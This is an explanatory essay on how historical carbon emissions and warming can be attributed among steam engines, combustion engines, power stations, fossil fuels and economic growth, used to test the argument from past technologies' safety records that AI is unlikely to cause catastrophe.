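# Blame for climate change among steam power, combustion engines and electrification, and what it means for arguments about AI risk

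## The argument from past technologies' safety records, and why climate change complicates it

Some people argue from past technologies' safety records that artificial intelligence (AI) is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Steam engines, electricity and petrol engines each changed working life and killed many people, but none of them caused civilisation to collapse. They reason that AI looks like the next technology of that kind, so it probably won't either. Climate change complicates this argument. By burning coal, oil and gas, people have warmed the Earth by more than one degree Celsius since the late nineteenth century, and they did a large part of that burning in steam engines, vehicle engines and power stations. Whether the warming counts against those inventions depends on what one considers its cause, and people who agree on the physics can still disagree about that.

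Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts many further inventions.
2. Earlier general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and electricity, caused no catastrophe.
3. A new member of a class will probably turn out like the earlier members, unless there is some particular reason to expect otherwise.
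4. So AI will probably cause no catastrophe.

Premise 2 is a claim about a safety record, meaning the list of large harms that count against a technology or class of technologies. The argument works only if this list is empty or nearly empty.

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg popularized the idea of a general-purpose technology in a 1995 paper, using it for technologies that spread to most sectors, keep improving and prompt inventions in the industries that adopt them. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar revised the definition in 2005. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) adopts their version, in which such a technology starts with a lot of room for improvement and ends up widely used, with many different applications and many spillovers into the rest of the economy. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone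 admit that this definition is very broad. It is also based on economic reach and not on danger, which affects the safety record of the technologies it covers. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare, as they point out, but few people regard them as a general-purpose technology, because their economic uses are so narrow. The safety record of general-purpose technologies therefore leaves out the invention that many people would name first as dangerous.

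Forecasters call the class in premise 3 a reference class, meaning the set of past cases they compare with a new case to estimate how likely an outcome is. A car insurer, for example, might look at accidents among drivers in the same city, then narrow the set by the driver's age or type of car. This example comes from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter of Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Choosing a class is harder for rarer events. They quote Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, on the prospect of Greece leaving the euro, which could be classed as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion, and each class may give a different frequency.

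### Who argues this way, and how far they go

Narayanan and Kapoor seem at first to support the argument. The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, writes that they place AI in the lineage of electricity, the car and the internet. That summary is accurate but incomplete. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they write that even electricity and the internet are "'normal' in our conception", and that AI is normal in the same sense.

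"AI as Normal Technology" draws mostly a lesson about speed from earlier technologies. It cites the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric dynamos left almost no trace in the productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign whole buildings around electric power before it paid. The paper expects AI to take decades to spread too. It also draws a lesson about regulation from steamboat operators, mine owners, meatpackers and early aviation firms, who all cut corners on safety to undersell one another and stopped when regulators made them bear the cost. Its use of history runs against the safety-record argument when it turns to harm. It cites the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for damage (crowded cities, harsh work, inequality) and warns that AI may do similar damage.

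*AI as Normal Technology* instead bases its case against catastrophe on people's ability to keep control of AI systems by auditing and monitoring them, limiting what they can access and strengthening the defenses of whatever an attacker would target. A September 2025 guide for its readers says that control is possible without alignment (getting a system to share its makers' aims), and that "it doesn't even seem particularly hard". The guide summarizes the thesis as "we should treat AI like we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies". One could accept this advice about handling AI and still think that coal and oil were handled badly.

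They also don't offer a base rate, meaning the frequency of an outcome within a reference class. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write, "We have not tried to quantify probabilities", and add that AI risk has "no useful reference class". In the 2024 essay, they consider several classes that other people have tried, including the Industrial Revolution, and reject them all, arguing that none bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree. Still, they have rejected the inference that AI is probably safe because electricity was.

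*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that *AI as Normal Technology* jumps from the claim that impacts arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies, and from there to calling it normal. This criticism is partly fair, because the latter paper does assume that AI resembles past technologies closely enough for known patterns, such as slow diffusion, to apply unless specific evidence suggests otherwise. But climate change calls into question the tally of past catastrophes, which is separate from this assumption about how fast technologies spread.

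*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes a forecasting experiment in which a related argument appeared. Over eight weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute had eleven people who were worried about AI debate eleven sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters", generalists with strong records at predicting world events. The sceptics finished with a median 0.12% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the worried group with 20%. Part of the gap arose because the sceptics started from the assumption that "the world usually changes slowly", while the worried group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both sides were arguing from history, but the sceptics' argument concerns the pace of change, so it would still hold if some past machine turned out to have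 done enormous harm slowly.

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) collects reference classes for the arrival of AI that outperforms people generally. Based on one of them, past inventions that might have seemed threatening, the estimated chance of human extinction from such an invention is about 4% on average. Freitas-Groff thinks advanced AI perhaps fits most obviously into this class. But he acknowledges that somebody has to decide which inventions looked threatening, and that the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption because nobody has ever observed a human extinction.

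The lack of any observed extinction matters for what "catastrophe" can mean in premise 2. Rosenberg and colleagues define it as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, with world output below $1 trillion a year, or fewer than a million people alive, for at least a million years. Neither climate change nor anything else has met that standard so far. If something had, almost nobody would be left to record it, so the absence of such catastrophes is much weaker evidence of safety than it looks. For the record to tell us much about the next technology, "catastrophe" has to include harms that people can survive and count. Climate change is then about the most obvious candidate, because it warms the whole planet and will last for centuries.

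### Steam, combustion and electricity

Steam power came first. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of a coal mine in the English Midlands. James Watt's separate condenser, patented in 1769, let an engine do the same work on far less coal, so factories far from the mines could afford one. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone date the first wave of steam power to 1770–1800 and its spread through textiles and railways to 1825–1850.

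The internal combustion engine burns its fuel inside the cylinder, which makes it small and light enough to drive a vehicle. Étienne Lenoir built one that ran on gas in 1860, Nikolaus Otto built his four-stroke version in 1876, and Karl Benz patented a petrol-driven car in 1886. Ford's Model T, introduced in 1908, made cars affordable for ordinary American households.

Electrification began in the same decades. Edison opened his Pearl Street station in New York in 1882, and over the following years alternating current made it practical to send power over long distances. Most factories and homes were not connected until well into the twentieth century.

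Steam engines, steam turbines and petrol engines are prime movers, machines that turn a source of energy into motion, whereas electricity is an energy carrier that has to be produced from another source. An electric motor gives off no smoke, but some prime mover had to turn the generator that supplies it. Coal-fired steam engines did this at Pearl Street. Today, steam turbines do it in coal and nuclear stations, and water turbines do it at dams. A tonne of coal burned in a power station can therefore be counted under both steam and electricity, and how much carbon electrification is responsible for depends partly on what its suppliers burned.

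### Why the emissions of 1850 still count

Carbon dioxide differs from most pollutants in how long its effect lasts. Rain washes soot and sulphur out of the air within days or weeks, and methane breaks down in roughly a decade. The oceans and plants take up only about half of the carbon dioxide that people emit in the first few decades, and some of the rest stays in the air for thousands of years. Over time the oceans absorb more of the gas, which on its own would cool the surface, but the deep water also warms and draws less heat down from above, and these two effects roughly cancel. The warming from a given tonne therefore reaches about its full size within a decade or so and then stays nearly level for centuries. As a result, the warming that carbon dioxide causes follows cumulative emissions, all the carbon dioxide released since some starting year, in close to a straight line:

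$$\Delta T \approx \kappa \,(E_{1850} + E_{1851} + \dots + E_{\text{today}})$$

Here each $E$ is one year's emissions and $\kappa$ is the warming per tonne. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, put $\kappa$ at about 0.45°C per trillion tonnes in its 2021 report, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. The sum gives a tonne the same weight whatever year it was emitted. A tonne from a Lancashire mill in 1850 adds about as much to today's warming as a tonne from a car exhaust in 2010, though total emissions were far higher in the later period.

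One consequence is that a technology's safety record can omit a major harm for a very long time. A careful list of steam's harms in 1900 would have included boiler explosions, deaths in the pits and filthy air. Svante Arrhenius had calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but Guy Callendar did not argue from temperature records that the warming had begun until 1938, and few of his colleagues believed him. Nobody in 1900 would have counted warming against whichever technology turns out to deserve the blame. AI's record is only a few years long, and even the internet's is short by comparison.

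The other consequence makes the problem easier. Because tonnes of carbon dioxide add up, dividing the blame for the warming they cause means dividing the tonnes. We can use physics to work out how much warming each tonne causes, but not to decide whether a tonne belongs to the engine, the coal or the customer who wanted the cloth.

### Machines, fuels or growth

An attribution rule determines how much of a harm to assign to each cause. People often apply such rules without stating them. Narayanan and Kapoor apply one in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay when they say that the help a terrorist might get from a chatbot doesn't make bioterror an AI risk, "any more than it is an internet risk", because information about bioweapons is already widely available online.

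The three main candidates for blame for climate change are steam power, coal and economic growth, and ordinary descriptions of the Industrial Revolution do not separate them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, for example, describe the years 1770–1800 as a change from water power to the large-scale use of coal, name steam power as the technology of that change, and also use "industrial revolution" for the wider shift to self-sustaining economic growth. They did not need to separate the three for their purposes.

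The case for blaming the machines is that they made it worthwhile to burn so much fuel. People had heated their homes with coal for centuries before Newcomen, but the steam engine created a new use for coal, and the combustion engine later did the same for oil. On this view, the warming is part of the safety record of the general-purpose technologies themselves.

Someone could blame the fuels for climate change, because the carbon came from coal, oil and gas. A steam engine can run on wood from replanted forests and a generator can run on falling water, whereas coal releases its carbon even in a kitchen grate. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's list of general-purpose technologies includes steam power but not coal, so harm blamed on coal would not count against the safety record of that class.

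Total emissions kept rising even as engines improved and each unit of work needed less fuel, because there were more people and each of them, on average, bought and travelled more. This explanation blames industrial growth, which isn't an invention and has no safety record of its own. But economists think general-purpose technologies do a good deal to drive growth, so anyone who blames growth still has to decide whether some of that blame belongs to the technologies.

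## The case for blaming the machines

Steam engines created a new demand for coal, with no obvious limit. Demand for heat is limited, because a family with a warm house doesn't need more. But engines could use coal to do work previously done by horses, water wheels, sails and people, and nobody has yet found a limit to how much of that work people want.

Engines also increased the supply of fuel. Newcomen's engines drained pits that water would otherwise have closed, and steam locomotives and steamships later carried coal to buyers far from any mine, burning some of it on the way. Nineteenth-century oil refiners wanted kerosene for lamps and struggled to sell the petrol that came with it until cars created a market. Electricity then brought coal's energy to places where nobody would have tolerated a furnace, such as office lifts and hospital wards.

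Machines also commit their owners to a particular fuel. A petrol car cannot run on firewood, and a coal-fired power station usually runs for several decades. Lamb et al. (2021), in *A review of trends and drivers of greenhouse gas emissions by sector*, note that coal-fired electricity dominates emissions from energy supply, and that much of it comes from a small number of heavily polluting plants that governments find politically hard to close.

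Safety records also support this view, since they usually count boiler explosions against steam power and road deaths against the car, even though careless owners and drunk drivers contributed to them. The engine is easier to blame for exhaust than for a crash, because it emits exhaust when it works exactly as designed, while a crash happens when something goes wrong. Economists credit steam power rather than coal with cheap cloth and fast travel, so it would be inconsistent to blame coal rather than steam power for the smoke.

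People who blame the fuels reply that the same machines could have run on something else. The case against the machines also depends on how much of the carbon dioxide came from them, which we can estimate. If nearly all of it came from elsewhere, the reasoning above would matter very little.

### From economic sectors to machines

The longest record that divides emissions by economic sector is the Community Emissions Data System (CEDS), a public inventory that begins in 1750. When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses CEDS figures, it groups them under headings such as power plants, industry, homes and shops, and farming. The steam engine in an 1880 cotton mill therefore falls under the same heading as the furnace in a foundry.

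None of the standard inventories divides emissions among steam engines, combustion engines and power stations. The division below is an estimate made here, and it required several choices:

- Power stations take all the carbon dioxide from generating electricity, even though steam turbines drive most of the generators. Entering it under steam as well would count it twice.
- Power stations also take the emissions of plants that sell heat, because statisticians usually report electricity and heat together. This overstates electrification's part, most of all in Russia. There, heat production accounts for about 40% of emissions, according to Visualizing Energy's *Global anthropogenic emissions of carbon dioxide, 1750-2022*, an article from a university-based research project.
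- Combustion engines take all the oil that people burn in transport. That includes jet engines, which also burn their fuel inside the machine, and (wrongly, but the amount is small) ships whose oil-fired boilers drove steam turbines.
- Steam engines take only the coal that fed locomotives, ships, mine pumps and factory engines.
- Tractors, bulldozers and private generators stay outside the three groups, because inventories mix their fuel with the other fuel of farms, building firms and factories. This understates the part of combustion engines.
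- Heat for homes, furnaces and chemical plants stays outside too, along with the energy that mines and refineries use to supply fuel.

For each of four periods, the estimate multiplies a rounded world total of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement by a share for each kind of machine. The shares for 1991–2021 are based on figures for 2018. Lamb et al. put that year's emissions at 13.9 billion tonnes from electricity and heat and 8.3 billion from transport. Fossil fuels and cement released roughly 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2018, so the shares were about 38% and 22%. The table uses 37% for power stations because their share was lower in the 1990s.

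The earlier shares are much rougher. Visualizing Energy attributes most of the carbon dioxide of 1850–1900 to coal for railways, iron and steel, steam-powered manufacturing and heating, but it gives no proportions, and the 40% for steam is a guess. In the twentieth century, combustion engines and power stations replaced steam engines. Electricity generation became the largest source of carbon dioxide, and transport grew quickly after the Second World War. Steam still has a 5% share for 1951–1990 because railways in China, India and eastern Europe kept using coal-fired locomotives.

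Carbon dioxide in billions of tonnes, with each machine's share of the period's total:

| Period | Fossil fuels and cement | Steam engines | Combustion engines | Power stations | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750–1900 | 45 | 18 (40%) | about 0 | about 0 | 27 |
| 1901–1950 | 190 | 57 (30%) | 19 (10%) | 19 (10%) | 95 |
| 1951–1990 | 560 | 28 (5%) | 112 (20%) | 140 (25%) | 280 |
| 1991–2021 | 930 | about 0 | 205 (22%) | 344 (37%) | 381 |
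| Whole period | 1,725 | 103 (6%) | 336 (19%) | 503 (29%) | 783 (45%) |

The machines account for 942 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 55% of the total from fossil fuels and cement. At the IPCC's central value of 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, that is roughly 0.4°C of warming, or about 0.25°C to 0.6°C across the IPCC's likely range. Power stations are responsible for a little over half of that warming.

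Steam came first, but its share is only 6%, mostly because emissions were much lower in its early years. In the 150 years to 1900, people released about 45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, which the world now releases in about fifteen months. For the same reason, the guesses about early steam hardly affect the result. Raising steam's share to 60% before 1900 and 45% in the next half-century adds about 38 billion tonnes, which moves the machines' combined share from 55% to 57%. The allocation of power stations matters far more. Counting steam turbines as steam engines could move nearly all of the stations' 503 billion tonnes from electrification to steam, giving steam up to 35% and electrification almost nothing.

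Adding up CEDS emissions year by year would give tidier numbers than these four periods, but it would not settle how nineteenth-century emissions were split between engines and furnaces, because the inventory's sector shares for those decades are themselves reconstructions.

### Dividing the warming effect itself

Counting tonnes works for carbon dioxide, but sectors also emit methane, soot and other substances that affect the climate in different ways. *Source attributions of radiative forcing by regions, sectors, and climate forcers* (Su, Tachiiri and colleagues, 2020) measures them all by radiative forcing, the change in the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it. Using emissions from 1850 to 2016, it estimates total forcing in 2016 at 2.2 watts per square metre, give or take 0.4.

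Forcing is awkward to divide because the pieces don't simply add up. Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before it. In the climate model that Su and colleagues used, the forcing from carbon dioxide is

$$F = 5.35 \,\ln\left(\frac{C}{278}\right)$$

where $C$ is its concentration in parts per million and 278 is the level before industrialization. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the concentration has reached 408, and that power stations added 80 of the extra 130 parts and cars added 50. The forcing is then 2.05 watts. Deleting the power stations from the model lowers it by 1.17 watts, and deleting the cars lowers it by 0.70. Those two amounts come to 1.87, so nearly 0.2 watts belong to nobody.

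To close this gap, Su and colleagues adapted a technique called the normalized marginal method. It works as follows:

1. Run the model with all emissions and record the forcing from one agent, such as carbon dioxide.
2. Cut a single source, for example carbon dioxide from Chinese road and rail transport, by 0.1% in every year. Run the model again and record the tiny drop in forcing.
3. Repeat this for every region, sector and substance that contributes to that forcing.
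4. Add up all the drops and divide each drop by the sum, which gives each source's share.
5. Multiply each share by the full forcing from step 1.

In symbols, if $F_{\text{all}}$ is the forcing with all emissions and $F_i$ the forcing after the small cut to source $i$, then

$$\alpha_i = \frac{F_{\text{all}} - F_i}{\sum_j \left(F_{\text{all}} - F_j\right)}, \qquad \text{contribution of } i = \alpha_i \, F_{\text{all}}$$

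In the invented example, the tiny cuts produce drops in the ratio of 80 to 50, so power stations get 62% of the forcing, or 1.26 watts, and cars get the other 0.79, for a total of 2.05. Su and colleagues also ran each pair of simulations 200 times, varying the emissions data and using different plausible climate settings, to estimate a margin of error for every contribution. Including the future scenarios they studied, this took 5.3 million runs.

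The last step is a bookkeeping convention. Each source's effect is calculated as if that source were the last to arrive. These effects add up to less than the total, so they are all scaled up in proportion. Other conventions are possible, but under this one no emitter gains from having gone first or last, which fits the way carbon dioxide accumulates.

The resulting ranking resembles the one above. *Regional and sectoral attributions of recent climate change*, an earlier poster by Su, Tachiiri and colleagues, named energy, industry, transport and carbon dioxide from land use as the dominant contributors since 1850. The 2020 study also allows a lower bound for energy. Under a scenario that limits warming to 2°C, the sector's forcing in 2100 would be 0.42 watts after subtracting the carbon that people would remove from the air. Su and colleagues describe this as lower than the current level,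 so energy must have contributed more than 0.42 of the 2.2 watts in 2016, or at least roughly a fifth.

This supports putting power stations at the top, but the study's twelve sectors match the machines only loosely. Coal mines and oil wells have no separate heading, and surface transport covers both the steam locomotive of 1900 and the modern lorry. Industry's high ranking weakens the case for blaming the machines, because the International Energy Agency says that industrial emissions come mainly from burning fossil fuels for process heat, so most of them never passed through an engine. *Mapping out key sources of emissions for climate change mitigation* (2022), a press release from Japan's National Institute for Environmental Studies, reports that industry and energy also stay at the top for the rest of the century in the low-emission scenarios that the same group modelled later.

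### What cooling particles do to the shares

A coal-fired power station without filters emits carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and sulphur dioxide, which cools it. The sulphur dioxide turns into aerosols, tiny airborne particles that reflect sunlight and make clouds brighter and longer-lived. *Mitigating climate disruption in time* estimates that cooling aerosols from the same sources have masked nearly half of the warming effect (positive forcing) of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and land use.

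The effect is larger still for power stations. *New study shows how sectoral emissions shape today's warming and tomorrow's risks*, a press release from the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, summarizes a journal article by its climate scientist Brian Buma and others. The article tracks 33 substances emitted by seven sectors since 1750. In sectors that emit a lot of carbon dioxide, such as industry and power generation, cooling substances currently mask 50–80% of the warming. Power generation accounts for only about 4% of current net warming. Farming and the production and distribution of fossil fuels, which emit a lot of methane and few cooling particles, each cause about a quarter of it.

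Power stations account for 29% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement in the table above, and about 20% once deforestation is included. A person could use the same history to report that electrification caused a fifth of the problem or a twenty-fifth of it, depending on the measure. If net warming to date were the right measure, electricity would bear fairly little of the blame, and the largest contributors would include cattle and leaking gas wells.

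That measure is not enough on its own. The particles are much shorter-lived than the carbon dioxide, so the 4% holds only as long as the world's power stations keep polluting. EDF projects that as the particles' cooling effect fades, power generation's share of the warming from present-day emissions will rise from 12% after ten years to 34% after a hundred. Farming's share will fall to 6% over the same hundred years because methane breaks down.

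If the cooling from particle pollution counts as a credit, a power station could also improve its climate record by removing its filters. China has made its air much cleaner, and a clean-air law of that kind raises the power sector's share of net warming without adding any carbon dioxide. The particles also cause disease and early death, which belong in a safety record in their own right. It makes more sense to count the carbon dioxide in full, count the deaths from dirty air separately, and treat the cooling as a temporary effect that masks warming until the air gets cleaner.

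The problem is milder for combustion engines because petrol contains far less sulphur than coal. Ships were the exception until 2020, when international rules cut the sulphur in most of their fuel.

### What the machines leave out

The 783 billion tonnes in the table's last column are 45% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement. Much of this came from heating buildings and cooking. Homes were a major source before 1900, particularly in Europe and North America, and oil and gas later replaced much of the coal. Lamb et al. put the direct emissions of buildings at 3.3 billion tonnes in 2018, or 6% of the world's greenhouse gases. All their totals convert other gases to the amount of carbon dioxide with a similar warming effect over a century.

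Iron and steel are the largest industrial item in the early record. A blast furnace burns coke, which is baked coal, to melt the ore and remove its oxygen. Removing the oxygen would produce carbon dioxide even if the heat came from another source. Steam engines blew air into many of these furnaces, and railways bought enormous amounts of the iron, but the coke in the furnaces did not power any machines.

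Making cement releases process emissions, which come from a chemical reaction rather than from burning fuel. Kilns heat limestone until it breaks down into lime and carbon dioxide, and each tonne of pure limestone gives off about 0.44 tonnes of the gas. These emissions add up to about 45 billion tonnes, under 3% of the table's total, though their annual share is now closer to 4%. Changing the engine or the fuel would not remove them as long as builders want ordinary cement.

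The table says nothing about forests. Carbon Brief's *Which countries are historically responsible for climate change?* credits the United States with 509 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide since 1850, including land use and forestry, and gives this as some 20% of the world total. That implies a total of about 2,500 billion tonnes. Taking away the 1,725 billion from fossil fuels and cement leaves roughly 775 billion for clearing forests, draining peat and ploughing grassland. The world's carbon dioxide then divides into three fairly similar parts:

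| Source | Billion tonnes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engines, combustion engines and power stations | 942 | 38% |
| Other fossil fuel use and cement | 783 | 31% |
| Land use | about 775 | 31% |

The land-use figure is the least certain of these. Lamb et al. give an uncertainty of 50% for carbon dioxide from land, compared with 8% for carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels. Clearing forest also has a cooling effect, because fields and pasture are usually paler than forest and reflect more sunlight. Su and colleagues estimate this cooling at 0.16 watts per square metre, which is small but not negligible beside a total of 2.2.

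Farming adds methane from cattle and flooded rice fields and nitrous oxide from fertilizer and manure. Ritchie, in *Who has contributed most to global warming?*, combines these with carbon dioxide and finds that by 2021 fossil fuels and industry had caused 1.1°C of warming and agriculture and land use just over 0.5°C. The total is higher than the measured warming because it leaves out the cooling particles. In 1851, before most of the world had seen an engine, agriculture and land use accounted for more than 80% of the small amount of warming up to then.

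Another part of the remainder comes from refrigerants and other gases that also damage the ozone layer. Su and colleagues could not assign 0.23 watts per square metre of the forcing from these gases to any region, which is a tenth of all forcing in 2016.

Present-day emissions give nearly the same proportion as historical carbon dioxide. In 2018 the world released 58 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, which Lamb et al. divide by direct source into energy systems (34%), industry (24%), farming and other land use (21%), transport (14%) and buildings (6%). Electricity and heat, which are part of energy systems, make up 24% of the world total, and adding transport brings this to 38%. Assigning power stations' emissions to electricity users would shrink the share for electricity and heat, but it would not change how much the machines emitted.

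The machines' share could fairly be put somewhat above 38%. Emissions from energy systems also include about 6 billion tonnes from supplying fuel, for example through refining and leaks, and engines and power stations burn a large part of that fuel. If we assign them 60% of these emissions, in line with their share of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement that year, their share of all greenhouse gases in 2018 rises to about 45%, which is still less than half.

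The figures do not support the strong claim that the machines caused climate change, but they do support a weaker one. Engines and power stations released more carbon dioxide than all land clearing, and more than all other uses of fossil fuel. That carbon dioxide alone has warmed the planet by something like 0.4°C. The weaker claim may be enough for the safety-record argument. A mark, meaning one large harm that someone enters against one technology, does not require the technology to be the only cause, just as a road death can count against cars even when the driver was at fault. If 0.4°C of lasting warming counts as a large harm, the claim that earlier general-purpose technologies did no great damage is already doubtful, however much warming land clearing caused. But the 0.4°C is the total for all the machines. Steam engines that burned their own coal account for only about 0.05°C of it,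 which would be a much less alarming mark on its own.

Machines also contributed indirectly to the remaining emissions, and some of that contribution probably ought to count. Railways opened the North American prairie to the plough, refrigerated steamships gave Argentine ranchers customers in London, and chainsaws and lorries made it cheaper to clear the Amazon. Lamb et al. find that farming and land use are the largest source of emissions in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia, and much of the land clearing there now depends on diesel. But it is hard to know where to stop. Engines helped to make nearly everything in a modern economy cheaper, so a rule that blamed them for whatever they made possible would blame them for almost all emissions since 1850. That would be a different argument, one about industrial growth as a whole.

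Even that extension is hard to apply to home heating and coke smelting. Coal fires in homes are older than the steam engine, and so is coke smelting, which Abraham Darby managed at Coalbrookdale in 1709. Both grew hugely in the age of steam, helped by cheap coal from drained pits. But neither needs an engine to release its carbon, and coal is what they have in common with a coal-fired power station.

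## The case for blaming fossil fuels

People who blame the fuels start from chemistry. Burning a kilogram of carbon releases about 3.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide, whether it burns in a grate, a blast furnace or a locomotive. An engine turns part of the heat into motion, so its design affects how much fuel a job needs, but all the carbon comes from the fuel.

If an engine does an amount of useful work $W$, its emissions of fossil carbon dioxide are

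$$E = \frac{W \times c}{\eta}$$

An engine releases $c/\eta$ of fossil carbon dioxide per unit of work, where $c$ is the amount its fuel releases per unit of heat and $\eta$ is its efficiency, the fraction of heat it turns into work. For each kilowatt-hour of heat, coal releases about 340 grams, diesel about 265 and natural gas about 200. Newcomen's engines were at best about 1% efficient, so they released at least about 34 kilograms per kilowatt-hour of pumping. A modern coal-fired power station is around 40% efficient and releases about 0.85 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. Even a perfect engine would release 340 grams if it ran on coal, but a change of fuel can bring $c$, and therefore emissions, to zero at any efficiency.

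On this view the machines are neutral. But the formula treats $W$ as given, and most of the disagreement with people who blame the machines is about $W$.

### Each machine without fossil carbon

Steam engines can run on any heat source that can boil water. American steamboats and locomotives burned mostly wood until about 1870. Trees had taken the carbon in that wood out of the air within the previous century or so, and new trees could take it back if allowed to grow. American farmers often kept the land clear for crops, so much of the carbon stayed in the air. Sugar mills are a cleaner example because many burn bagasse, the crushed stalks of sugarcane, which grows back within a year or two. The French inventor Augustin Mouchot ran a small steam engine on sunlight at the Paris exhibition of 1878.

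Electricity is the best example. On 30 September 1882, less than four weeks after Edison opened his coal-fired station at Pearl Street, a waterwheel on the Fox River in Appleton, Wisconsin, began turning an Edison dynamo that lit a paper mill and its owner's house. Both stations used Edison equipment and produced the same kind of electricity, but only Pearl Street burned coal.

Combustion engines can run on fuels that don't come from oil. One of the diesel engines shown at the Paris exhibition of 1900 ran on peanut oil. After oil prices jumped in 1973, Brazil's government launched a national programme in 1975 to make ethanol, a form of alcohol, from sugar cane. By the mid-1980s more than nine in ten new cars sold there ran on ethanol alone, with only modest changes to their engines. Buyers went back to petrol when ethanol ran short around 1990, and returned to ethanol after 2003, when manufacturers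 began selling cars that accept any mixture of the two. Growing cane still uses fossil fuels, because growers use diesel tractors and fertilizer made from natural gas, but estimates commonly put cane ethanol's emissions 60–80% below those of petrol, provided that nobody clears forest to plant the cane.

These cases show that steam engines, power grids and cars can run without fossil fuels, but not that there was enough wood, cane or falling water to replace coal and oil across whole economies. Whether there was enough depends on what people would have done without coal and oil.

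### Equally electrified countries with very different emissions

If electrification itself caused the emissions, countries with similar access to electricity should emit similar amounts per kilowatt-hour they use. Nearly every household in Brazil, France and Poland has electricity. The table gives rounded 2024 figures based on data from Ember, an energy think tank.

| Country | Main sources of electricity | Use per person (kWh) | CO₂ per kWh (g) | CO₂ per person from electricity (tonnes) |
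|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Nuclear, hydro | 7,000 | 45 | 0.3 |
| Brazil | Hydro, wind, solar | 3,500 | 100 | 0.4 |
| Poland | Coal, wind, solar | 4,500 | 615 | 2.8 |

The average French person uses about 50% more electricity than the average Pole but causes about a ninth as much in emissions by using it. Both countries rely on steam turbines, and the difference in emissions comes from what heats the water.

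Poland can also be compared with its own recent past, because it moved away from coal power between 2021 and 2025 without becoming less electrified. *Solar and wind power have grown quickly in Poland, but coal still dominates* (Ritchie and Arriagada, 2026) reports that coal's share of Polish electricity fell from 71% to 50% over those years, while the share from solar and wind rose from 11% to 25%.

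Ember counts emissions over the whole life of a power station, including construction and methane leaks from coal mines, which is why the figures for France and Brazil aren't zero. It uses a typical value for hydroelectricity, which probably understates Brazil's emissions because vegetation rotting in tropical reservoirs gives off methane. A few shallow reservoirs in the Amazon, such as Balbina, may warm the climate more than a coal station with the same output.

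According to Our World in Data's *CO₂ emissions*, the choice of energy sources is a key reason why total emissions per person are much lower in France, Britain and Portugal than in Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium, where living standards are similar.

These countries' resources influenced their choice of power stations. France had little cheap coal left when it began its large nuclear programme in 1974, Brazil has enormous rivers, and Poland has a great deal of coal. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to how easily Poland could have done what France did. But it fits the claim that the fuel matters more than the machine, because the countries' emissions differ according to the energy sources available to them.

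### Coal, oil and gas

Totals by fuel are much more certain than the totals by machine in the previous section, because governments and companies have long recorded how much coal, oil and gas they produced and traded, but few recorded which machines burned the fuel. The main source is the Global Carbon Budget, a yearly account of where carbon dioxide comes from and where it goes. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, 2026) puts cumulative fossil emissions from 1850 to 2024 at 495 ± 25 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 1,815 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The table below multiplies the carbon dioxide total by each source's share, then by the IPCC's central value of 0.45°C per trillion tonnes.

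| Source | Share | CO₂ (billion tonnes) | Warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 46% | 835 | 0.38 |
| Oil | 35% | 635 | 0.29 |
| Natural gas | 15% | 270 | 0.12 |
| Limestone in cement | 3% | 55 | 0.02 |
| Flaring (burning off unwanted gas) | 1% | 20 | 0.01 |

Everything except the cement comes from fossil fuels, which caused about 0.8°C of warming. The machines account for roughly 0.4°C, so blaming the fuels explains about twice as much warming with one kind of cause. It also covers home heating and coke smelting, which the case against the machines leaves out, without needing a special argument for either.

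In the yearly figures that Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) reproduces, coal accounted for 96% of fossil emissions in 1900 and 65% in 1950. Oil overtook coal in 1968, but coal took the lead again in 2005. Adding up the yearly figures shows that nearly two fifths of all the carbon dioxide from coal since 1850 has been emitted since 2000, decades after most railways scrapped their steam locomotives. This suggests that the fuel is the lasting cause. A critic can fairly answer that much of the coal moved to power stations, where it still drives steam turbines.

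The 2026 carbon budget comes close to testing the case for blaming fuels, because the supply of one fuel shrank while the machines that burn it stayed in place. *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, published by the Global Carbon Project research network on 10 November 2026, projects that fossil emissions will fall by 0.4% this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes. It projects that emissions from oil will fall by 1.9% and from gas by 0.3%, while those from coal will rise by 0.6%. The range for the total runs from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, so emissions may not fall at all.

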